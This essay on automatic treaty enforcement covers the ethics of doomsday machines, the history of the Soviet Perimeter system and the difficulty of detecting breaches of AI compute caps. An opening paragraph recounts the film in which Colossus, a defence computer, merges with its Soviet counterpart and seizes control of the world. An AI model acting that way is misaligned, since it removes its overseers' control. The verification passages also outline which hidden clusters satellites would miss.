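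In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), several planets have kept the peace by creating a force of robot police. Klaatu, their envoy to Earth, explains that the planets have given the robots absolute power to punish aggression and cannot take it back. No planet owns the robots, so no planet has to trust another to be fair. This is the most attractive form of automatic enforcement in the four stories and the closest to a mutual treaty. But Earth never agreed to it, and Klaatu simply warns its people to live in peace or be obliterated. The arrangement is also not quite as irrevocable as he claims. He teaches a woman a three-word command, which she uses to stop his robot from destroying the Earth, and presumably anyone else who learned it could do the same.

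In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear arsenal to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines ask for a link. When the alarmed governments cut the connection, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town, and the machines merge and take control of the world. The defences meant to protect Colossus from enemies also stop the Americans from interfering with it. Each government had also assumed that the machines would remain opponents, and had no plan in case they did not.

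Liu Cixin's novel *Death's End* (2010) leaves the decision to a person. Humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of the aliens' planet, which would lead other civilisations to destroy it and probably the Earth too. One man, Luo Ji, guards the switch for half a century, and the aliens believe he would use it. When he retires, the public chooses a kinder successor, Cheng Xin. The equipment is the same, but the aliens expect her not to use it. They attack within minutes of the handover, and she cannot bring herself to act. A treaty penalty that depends on a president's decision has the same weakness, since its credibility can change at every election.

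### Proving that the machine works

A doomsday machine deters a government only if that government believes the machine exists, is switched on and cannot be stopped. The last is the hardest to prove, because the owner could show foreign inspectors the computer and the sensors but could hardly prove that no engineer had left a hidden off switch.

Schwartz and Horowitz, whose survey experiments tested how British citizens and MPs respond to automated nuclear threats, discuss in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) why a state may struggle to convince others that its threats are automated. Leaders hate to give up control of important decisions, so other governments may doubt any claim that they have done so. Inspecting the source code might help, but no state is likely to share it, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. A government is also tempted to bluff, since pretending to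 have a machine deters anyone who believes the claim, without the risk of a real one going off by accident.

The historical record gives a target further reason for doubt. Reiter argues that states do not automate commitments to go to war, because their leaders want to be able to stay out of what he calls "the wrong war". When states bind themselves, they do so as loosely as they can. If he is right, a target should start by assuming that a doomsday machine is a bluff. Reiter limits this argument to war, and expects leaders to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility does less harm. Trade sanctions may be such a case.

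Even so, a target that thinks the machine is probably a bluff may still give way. In the earlier game, a breach gained the violator 4 units. A real device punished 90% of breaches and 5% of innocent states, and the penalty was 10. If b is the violator's estimate of the chance that the device is real, and it expects no punishment otherwise, it complies when

b × (0.9 − 0.05) × 10 > 4,

which means that b must be above about 47%. If the penalty is 1,000, b need only be above about 0.5%, or roughly 1 in 200. A government that threatens ruin therefore needs to convince others of very little. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a target need not be certain. They suggest that a claim might seem more plausible if it came from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat who did not trust his own army. A leader's public statement might also help, because being caught in a lie would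 make later threats harder to believe.

This helps a bluffer less than it seems to. If a 1-in-200 chance is enough, the other side can make the same claim about a machine of its own, and each government then has reason to fear punishment whatever it does. The target may also decide to attack the machine before it is finished.

Smaller penalties must be more credible to deter, but they are much easier to demonstrate. No one can fully test a doomsday machine, while a government could shut down a few of its own AI chips in front of inspectors, and anyone can read a sanctions law to see whether it contains a waiver.

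### Whether a warning justifies the penalty

In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander asked whether a doomsday machine's penalties would be just if it worked and everyone knew about it. His machine is far more discriminating than Kahn's. It is a satellite that detects every crime and the criminal's state of mind. It uses a ray to kill anyone who knowingly commits a crime without an excuse, even if the crime is only deliberate overparking. Nobody can call it off once the crime has taken place, but it never harms people who act by mistake, under duress or in ignorance of the device.

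Most people think hanging pickpockets would be excessive, so they might be expected to condemn the satellite too. Alexander tries to change their minds with other cases. A burglar telephones a householder to say that he is coming that night, has a weak heart, and might die if he has to search for hidden valuables. The householder hides them anyway, and comes home to find the burglar dead. A castle owner keeps his moat full even though a would-be intruder has told him, "I cannot swim." Few would say that either owner had punished anyone excessively, or had a duty to make the crime safer.

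Alexander finds no morally relevant difference between these cases and the satellite. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the harm is certain or strikes one time in three, or whether it comes at once or a year later. He concludes that proportion matters when the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but that preventing wrongs is a separate enterprise, which requires that the person have no right to do the act and have had adequate notice of the penalty. When both conditions are met, he thinks someone who still does the act has taken a fair gamble, though a poor one.

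He accepts the argument even in an extreme case. If 500 sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn, he writes, the sheriff may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, tell them it will start firing in five minutes, and leave. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the argument's premises.

The comparison with the moat is a likely weak point in Alexander's argument. A moat keeps the intruder out, whereas the satellite's ray strikes after the crime and need not prevent anything. The same distinction between denial and punishment arises in deterring states. Alexander acknowledges the difference but does not see why it should matter to the wrongdoer, who had the same warning in both cases. Someone who thinks it does matter could accept a mechanism that stops a forbidden training run but still ask for a separate justification for sanctions imposed afterwards.

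The philosopher Alan Goldman had already argued that a society does not gain the right to cut off thieves' hands by announcing that it will. Alexander replies that this merely asserts that proportion matters. But the example satisfies both of Alexander's rules, since the thieves have done wrong and were warned, and most people still find the penalty unjust. He needs at least a further argument. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, first presented in 1987, also finds it far from obvious how warning someone helps to justify harming her.

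The philosopher Warren Quinn (1985) tries to supply the connection in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*. He starts from the right to protect oneself, which he thinks includes a right to threaten would-be attackers. He too imagines devices that punish automatically. People who use such a device do nothing to the wrongdoer after the crime, since they only created the threat beforehand. Quinn argues that if creating the threat did not violate the wrongdoer's rights, neither does the punishment that follows, and that ordinary punishment by human beings is morally equivalent to automatic punishment.

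Quinn's argument gives less support to severe penalties than Alexander's does. It derives the justification for a punishment from the justification for threatening it, so a state would first have to show that it was entitled to threaten something ruinous. Quinn was defending punishments that already seem just, such as confinement and loss of property.

He also thought it wrong to punish someone solely to deter others, because this uses the person as a means. Michael Otsuka disagrees in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* and argues that the right of self-protection can also justify such punishment. The dispute would matter for an AI cap if the enforcers made a small state's penalty unusually harsh to deter larger states.

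In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein judges the threat separately from the punishment. In her example, a military commander is allowed to threaten retaliation out of all proportion to the offence, although retaliating on that scale would usually be wrong. On that view, automation makes matters worse, because a machine without an override will carry out the threat, whereas a commander can still hold back.

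### Who is responsible when nobody can stop it

In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher Carlos Nino (1986) explained the trap cases differently. He argued that a thief who sets off a trap he knows about causes his own death, because his was the last voluntary act before it. In ordinary self-defence, the last voluntary act is the defender's blow, so the defender causes the harm. A penalty that nobody can stop resembles the trap. A council that has five days to cancel a penalty and votes to let it go ahead is closer to the defender, and has to justify the harm as its own.

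Alexander considered a similar case, in which the castle owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in the moat and can call them off with a whistle. Alexander suggests that if the owner would have to blow it, people have a strong incentive to build doomsday machines. This seems the wrong lesson, because an owner who throws away the whistle so that he will never have to use it is responsible for that choice. He would also be unable to call the crocodiles off a child who had fallen in.

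Alexander's satellite makes no mistakes, so it would never harm the child. He accepts that in a fallible system the risk of error should affect how severe the maximum punishment is. A trigger for an AI cap would be fallible, and a state penalised after a false alarm would have taken no gamble. The trigger might also punish a government that broke the cap by honest mistake, because a company had misled it or because it had counted the operations used after initial training differently from the other states. The satellite would take such mistakes into account, but a device that only reads a total would not.

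A remark by Alexander about speed bumps suggests a partial remedy. Speed bumps jolt a driver rushing a patient to hospital as well as a reckless one, but the authorities can compensate the first driver for the damage. Enforcers could likewise repay a state for sanctions imposed in error, if the penalty was small enough to repay.

### Penalties that fall on bystanders

Another limit of Alexander's defence is that it applies only to the person who was warned and chose to act, which matters more between states than within them. When a government breaks an AI cap, an embargo may put factory workers out of a job and leave hospitals in other countries short of equipment. Warning the government gives these people no way to avoid the penalty. Kahn made the same point about neutral countries in a nuclear war, whose people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

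The philosopher Gregory Kavka looked for the conditions under which a state might be justified in threatening innocent people. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. This intention would very probably prevent the attack, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be plainly wrong, because the deaths of many millions of innocent civilians would outweigh the benefits of punishing the leaders responsible and keeping them from dominating the post-war world.

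Kavka draws three paradoxes from this case. The nation is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention may save millions of lives. But a rational and good leader cannot form it, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. So it may be right for him to try to make himself a worse person, one who would retaliate.

Kavka thinks bluffing is usually a way out, but it is less promising for a government that makes decisions collectively, because spies or leaks may expose the bluff. The leader could also hand the decision to someone vengeful or to a machine. A machine spares him from having to corrupt himself, because he never has to intend to kill anyone later. But by switching it on, he accepts a risk of killing innocent people. Kavka compares this to driving too fast to get a sick person to hospital. By his argument, taking the risk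 is permissible only if it is small and the disaster the machine prevents is very large.

The philosopher David Lewis accepted much of Kavka's argument, but in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) he noted that a deterrent intention might still be wrong because it was too risky or unlikely to succeed. With a machine, the risk and the chance of success become the main questions. Some critics of nuclear deterrence have relied instead on the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan suspected that this argument does not capture what really troubles the people who accept it. Kahn's machine supports this suspicion, since it would leave nobody with an intention to retaliate and would still reassure almost no one.

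Kavka's conditions rule out Kahn's machine, because killing everyone on Earth is far worse than the five explosions that would set it off. They also rule out a devastating embargo against a state that has slightly exceeded an AI cap. The conditions would allow a much harsher threat if a breach were very likely to lead to a catastrophe, but the enforcers would need good evidence of that danger, which a count of operations does not provide. For ordinary breaches, a penalty confined to the offending cluster is easier to defend than an embargo on the whole country, though someone would still have to check what else was running on those chips.

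## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders were dead

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the one real system that resembles Kahn's doomsday machine. The Soviet Union began developing it in 1974 to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leaders who could order the launch. It entered service in January 1985. Perimeter would have fired the existing Soviet arsenal, so it added no destructive power. Witnesses still disagree about how much of the launch process was automatic.

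The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could still retaliate after decapitation, a first strike aimed at a country's leaders and their means of giving orders. American presidents dealt with this threat by letting generals launch on their own authority once the leaders were dead, but Bruce Blair (2014), a nuclear command specialist and former American missile launch officer, wrote that the idea was anathema in the centralised Soviet system. Soviet fears of decapitation grew in 1983, when the United States began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said in an interview recorded for the Pentagon that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions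 1965-1985*).

### From the switch to the launch

Perimeter lay dormant unless the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces, switched it on in a crisis. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the procedure from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff would send what he called a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. In a fail-deadly system, a loss of contact leads to the penalty rather than to safety. The message carried part of the codes that otherwise kept lower ranks from launching missiles, so the station could then act without hearing from Moscow again.

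Sensors would then look for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected these signs, the system would check whether any line to the General Staff's war room still worked. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reported that if a line was open and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, since someone was presumably alive to order a counter-attack. If the lines were dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing every rank in between.

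An earthquake could shake the sensors and a broken cable could cut a line, but both had to happen while the system was switched on to cause a false alarm. This made a false alarm much less likely than with a single sensor. But the conditions were not independent. In a conventional war, the leaders would probably have activated Perimeter and bombing might have cut the lines, so one stray nuclear explosion could have met the last condition.

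The last step was to launch the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russian nuclear forces edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

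Bypassing the crews removed a source of hesitation. Drawing on a history by the journalist David Hoffman, Beudot reports in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that under the earlier command system, many officers who received a launch order in exercises tried to call headquarters to check it. When a real alert went out by accident, all but one of the officers did nothing or called to ask. With Perimeter, any such doubts would have to come from the few people in the bunker.

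Soviet forces rehearsed the chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to the radio station, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

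The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the trigger, because nobody could test the sensors against a real attack on Moscow or find out what the officers in the bunker would do after one.

### How much the machine decided

In Blair's 1993 account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, gave the crew a larger role. His February 1994 article in the *New York Times* was titled *The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch*, and he later described the bunker crew as a last layer of sanity. Hoffman followed Yarynich's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). According to a summary of Hoffman's account in Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They could launch once they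 had confirmed that the switch was on, that contact with the commanders had stopped and that there were signs of nuclear strikes.

The three men agree that Perimeter had a crew, but disagree about whether the crew made a decision. Yarynich thought the officers might refuse, because there would be little point in retaliating "if half the globe is already wiped out". Hoffman was less hopeful, and expected a well-drilled crew to press the button once the checklist was complete. Blair called the system semi-automatic in 2007, but in 2014 he again wrote that it "automated retaliation".

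Even a crew with a real choice would have known very little, because officers cut off from the outside world would have had only their instruments to rely on. They could hardly have caught an error in those instruments. They could still have refused to kill millions of people, which a machine would not do, but that safeguard is different from catching errors.

Soviet planners considered a version without a crew. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a book review in The Independent, describes a scheme in which computers would store the warning and attack data and then order retaliation themselves. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another, in which the supreme commander would start a timed system at the first warning, and the command rockets would launch unless he sent an order to stop within a set period. He could cancel the strike if he learned that the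 warning was false, but it would go ahead if he was dead.

This was an automatic penalty with an override, an arrangement some people now propose for AI agreements. The planners rejected it because the order to stop might not get through. Communications are most likely to fail in a nuclear crisis, and losing them would have had the same effect as the leader's death. In the version the Soviet Union deployed, according to the chapter, a person has to order the command rockets to launch.

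Former Soviet officials interviewed by Hines and colleagues contradict one another about whether a fully automatic trigger entered service. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the interviews and described the conflict in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

| Witness | Position | Did the automatic trigger enter service? |
|---|---|---|
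| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Yes, but the leaders would switch it on only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Communist Party defence department | Yes, on the same condition |
| Andrian Danilevich | General on the General Staff | No, the military explored it and stopped work because it was too dangerous and unreliable |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile institute | No, his team designed it but the General Staff rejected it |

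Korobushin told John Hines in December 1992 that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later, Surikov told Hines that Marshal Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Either one of them was wrong or they used "Dead Hand" to mean different things.

Surikov is more believable on this point because he was describing the defeat of his own project, which people seldom invent. Korobushin, a retired general, had just been asked about an American policy that raised the prospect of attacks on Soviet leaders, and he answered that it would have been futile. He had reason to make the system sound unstoppable to an American. He may also have been describing the command rockets, which did work without crews at the missile silos.

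A Perimeter with a human crew is therefore the most likely version, but the evidence is weaker than the number of accounts suggests. Hines and his team wrote up both interviews from notes. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the chapter relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich. Hoffman also relied on Yarynich. The accounts also differ on the size of the crew, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, wrote that the decision was left to a single man.

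### Giving frightened leaders time to wait

In 1972, Soviet leaders heard a briefing on an imaginary American attack that killed 80 million of their citizens. Burr and Savranskaya write that when officers asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to push a button as part of the exercise, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". In a real crisis, he would have had a few minutes to decide whether a warning was genuine. He might have lost the chance to retaliate if he waited during a real attack, but he would have started a nuclear war if he launched on a false warning.

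Yarynich said Perimeter was a way out of this dilemma. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, retaliation would follow even if he was dead. Thompson also quotes Aleksandr Zheleznyakov as saying the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because there would be revenge whatever happened.

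A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let w be the chance that the warning is real. Suppose that the leader considers it equally bad to leave a real attack unanswered and to start a war over a false one. Without Perimeter, he launches as soon as w is above 50%. With Perimeter, let r be the chance that the system would retaliate after his death. Waiting is now a mistake only if the attack is real and the system fails, so he launches only when

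w(1 − r) > 1 − w.

If r is 90%, he will launch only if w is above about 91%. If r is only 50%, that threshold falls to about 67%. So Perimeter calms a leader only to the extent that he believes it will work, and his generals have to convince him that it will without being able to show him a full test.

The Soviet Union did not give up launching on warning, however. Korobushin said his control systems were mainly meant to fire as soon as launches were detected. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. Danilevich said better warning and quicker missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, which suggests that some in the General Staff saw launching faster, rather than waiting out an attack, as the answer to decapitation.

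There is also no public record of a leader switching Perimeter on during a crisis. The best-known Soviet false alarm came in September 1983, before the system entered service. Yarynich's account plausibly explains what Perimeter was for, but nobody can say whether the system ever prevented a hasty launch.

This reasoning applies only partly to an AI cap. If sanctions are certain to follow a proven breach, a government has less reason to bomb a data centre on suspicion. But while a leader who wants revenge can get it just as well an hour after an attack, shutting down a training run is useless once the run has finished. A government that fears the finished model, and not just that the breach will go unpunished, would still want to act before then.

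### A secret from the people it might have deterred

Dr. Strangelove's complaint about a secret doomsday machine also applies to Perimeter. The Soviet government never announced the system, so it could not have made an American president more cautious. Most outsiders first heard of it from Blair in 1993. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that even in 2009, when Thompson described it to former CIA director James Woolsey, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

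This makes Perimeter an odd test of Schelling's theory, in which a player binds himself so that his opponent will see the commitment and give way. Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviets' own leaders, who might panic, and the officers who might press them to strike first. Thompson calls it a self-deterrent. Yarynich later wondered whether Russia could also deter others by publicising it.

Secrecy may have made it harder for an enemy to target the command rockets or find ways to deceive the sensors. Announcing the system would also have revealed the fear of decapitation that led to it. These are guesses, since the Soviet government never explained why it kept the system secret.

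Russian officials have since become more willing to discuss Perimeter. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it existed and was on duty. In 2018 the Interfax news agency reported an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, and claimed in the headline that Perimeter had been modernised. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence, translates the headline. In 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

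All of this suggests that the system works, but most of it comes from people who would like Russia's enemies to believe that. Thompson said in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place at a lower level of alert. Hoffman (2012) wrote after Yarynich's death that Yarynich had taken personal risks to break through the secrecy, and few insiders have followed him. Outsiders have no public way to check whether the sensors work or whether the modernised version still needs a crew.

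Merely mentioning the system can now serve as a threat. At the end of July 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. If Medvedev meant to deter Trump, he drew a counter-threat. RAND has treated Dead Hand as a danger to its owner as well, and lists the system falsely indicating an attack as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war.

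### American rockets and British letters

The United States faced the same problem and built many of the same parts. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System kept rockets with transmitters ready to broadcast a launch order to bombers, submarines and missile crews if other links failed. The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors around the world to detect nuclear explosions. According to Thompson, it never connected the sensors to the rockets because it feared accidents. Officers had to launch the rockets, and other officers had to act on the order they broadcast.

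The United States relied on delegation instead. Blair reported that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as those on Perimeter's checklist. The arrangement lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Washington trusted generals with the decision, while Moscow preferred machinery and a few junior officers who could act only after their superiors had switched the system on. Neither method is plainly safer. A general may have better information than a crew in a sealed bunker, but he may also have his own views about when a war should start.

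In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, and it stays in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the prime minister's choices include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander.

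An enemy knows that the letters exist but not what they order, so they make retaliation possible but not certain, which is a weak commitment by Schelling's standards. But the submarine is hard to find and can stay at sea for weeks, so its commander has time to learn what has happened. Forces that can survive an attack remove much of the need for a fast trigger, whereas Perimeter's designers were working with missiles in fixed silos and a capital that might be destroyed within minutes.

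### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks. They thought that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and other new technologies would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. Modernising the existing command system would not solve this, in their view, because people would still have to decide quickly. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. They repeated their case in 2024.

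Their proposed system would have to act on a warning, when the evidence is weakest, in order to respond before an incoming missile hit. Perimeter waited for explosions so that a leader did not have to trust a warning. The proposed system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been no real missile attacks on the United States, and nobody could be confident that it would recognise an unusual false alarm.

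Luke O'Brien replied on the same site, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the United States should not build a dead hand. American missile submarines are a strong reason to agree with him, because an enemy who destroyed Washington would still have to expect retaliation from submarines he could not find, provided that someone with authority survived to order it. The need for such a survivor is the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's case, but the United States can meet it with protected command posts and a clear line of succession. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that he favoured using AI throughout the military but would hesitate to use it in nuclear command and control.

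### Promises to keep a human in control

American policy has since moved further from the proposal. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. The following month, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The clause sets no penalty for departing from that policy.

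Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would arguably satisfy all of these promises, since an officer has to launch the command rockets. Blair's version, in which the crew does little more than operate the equipment, might satisfy them too. The promises require a person at the last step but leave open what that person must be able to check, how long he must have, and whether he may refuse. They are also hard to verify, because an outsider who watched an officer turn a key could not tell whether the machine would have launched without him.

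Attempts to widen the commitment have met resistance. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use. The United States and China did not sign. Trump and Xi's oral understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 covered major military decisions in general. Russia, the only country known to have built a dead hand, was not a party to the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding.

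## Detecting a breach of an AI cap, and how often the trigger would be wrong

Perimeter's designers needed sensors for nuclear explosions, which few other events resemble. A breach of an AI cap is harder to recognise, because a data centre doing a forbidden training run looks much like one doing a legal run, and from a distance it may look like a cold store or a paper mill.

### What a trigger could measure

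*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. A developer would declare each large training run, and inspectors would test the declaration against other evidence. The enforcers would also have to make sure that nobody was using known data centres for undeclared runs, and that no state had a data centre they did not know about. A trigger could draw on four main signals.

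| Signal | How the enforcers would get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | The developer reports a run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same result | A violator would not declare the forbidden run |
| Chip activity | Chips log their own work, or devices on the cables copy the data that passes between chips | Many chips are not secure enough, and many of the devices do not exist yet |
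| Power use | Meters measure the electricity the chips draw | A meter shows how hard the chips are working but not what they are doing |
| Chip location | A registry records where each chip is, and the chip confirms its position | The position says nothing about use, and an owner could fake it |

The signals are stronger evidence when combined. Suppose a developer declares runs that would keep a data centre's chips busy for 60% of the month, but the power meter shows them at full load all month. The meter cannot show what the chips were doing during the undeclared 40%, but the developer now has to explain it.

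Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices until researchers have made much more progress. The methods governments could use soonest rely on people, such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. That makes automatic enforcement difficult, because a person has to judge whether a whistleblower is telling the truth. A machine could compare a meter reading with a limit, but the methods for producing such evidence are mostly still in development.

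### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcers' work into three tasks: preventing escape from monitoring, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. To prevent escape, inspectors would watch the chips in known buildings with cameras, meters and repeated runs. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole building. To track new chips, they would follow each one from the factory to a monitored site. This looks feasible because so few firms can make advanced chips. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. In the worst case, members could halt production.

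Koopmanschap and Barten think both tasks are technically manageable, though they leave aside the legal and political obstacles. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips.

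Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss many sites smaller than 100 megawatts, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers would be unusual on a building that small. Joshua Clymer tested a data-centre classifier that found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW threshold comes from this one study. They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

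The table shows what they say about clusters of different sizes and how long each cluster would need to break a cap. The times are scaled from the treaty drafters' estimate for 16 H100s. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit at 10^27 FLOP instead.

| Cluster | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chillers, which satellites mostly detect | Just over a day | About 3 years |
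| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

A low cap is much harder to police than a high one. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could break the draft treaty's limit in under two weeks, whereas a violator of a 10^27 cap would have to hide a far larger cluster. Even large sites may escape notice if their owners try to hide them.

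Electricity records can also help enforcers find data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. To find a data centre drawing only 100 kilowatts, enforcers would have to search among millions of ordinary businesses.

Infrared satellites have the same limitation. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that these satellites could spot data centres because their temperature changes little over the day, but doubt that they could tell an AI data centre from any other kind. An undeclared data centre found this way might belong to a bank, so the finding would justify an inspection but would be weak grounds for sanctions.

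Satellite images are still useful for checking what companies and governments claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and images of two sites, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), researchers had not seriously investigated whether states could detect data centres on the seabed.

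### A threshold that has to keep falling

As algorithms improve, dangerous models can be trained with less compute, so a fixed cap gradually stops keeping them out. At the threefold yearly improvement that the treaty drafters cite, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep out the same models. By then, a cluster too small for satellites to notice could exceed the lower cap within weeks. The enforcers would have to choose between keeping a cap that no longer matched the danger and lowering it to a level they could not monitor with their sensors.

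Koopmanschap and Barten also point to two trends that help a violator stay below the size that enforcers can detect. Newer chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings, and new training methods let developers spread a training run across distant machines, including some with consumer graphics chips.

A formula could lower the threshold automatically, but somebody would have to choose the rate in advance. If the formula assumed threefold progress each year and the true rate was fourfold, the cap would be about four times too high after five years.

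Even an up-to-date limit may not prevent the danger the negotiators feared. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could prove that a developer had stayed under a limit on operations and still not know whether the rule had dealt with the danger. A machine needs a rule with no room for interpretation, such as "no more than 10^24 operations in a training run". A developer could obey that rule and then improve the model with further training. The draft treaty guards against this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training. But limits on training do not prevent a developer from making a permitted model more powerful by running thousands of copies together.

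The same rule can catch harmless work. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins would break a plain cap if its training took 2 × 10^24 operations, although few people would expect it to become a superintelligence. Better sensors cannot correct such mistakes, because the count of operations would already be right.

### Why only one alarm in three might be right

Suppose the enforcers check a state every month, and each month there is a 1% chance that it is in breach. The trigger fires 95% of the time when the state is in breach and 2% of the time when it is not. Nobody has measured these rates for an AI cap, but a trigger with such rates sounds fairly accurate.

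In 10,000 such checks, there would be 100 breaches, and the trigger would catch 95 of them. The state would be complying in the other 9,900 checks, and the trigger would fire in 198 of those. So only 95 of the 293 firings, or about one in three, would be right. False alarms outnumber correct ones because compliance is 99 times as common as a breach.

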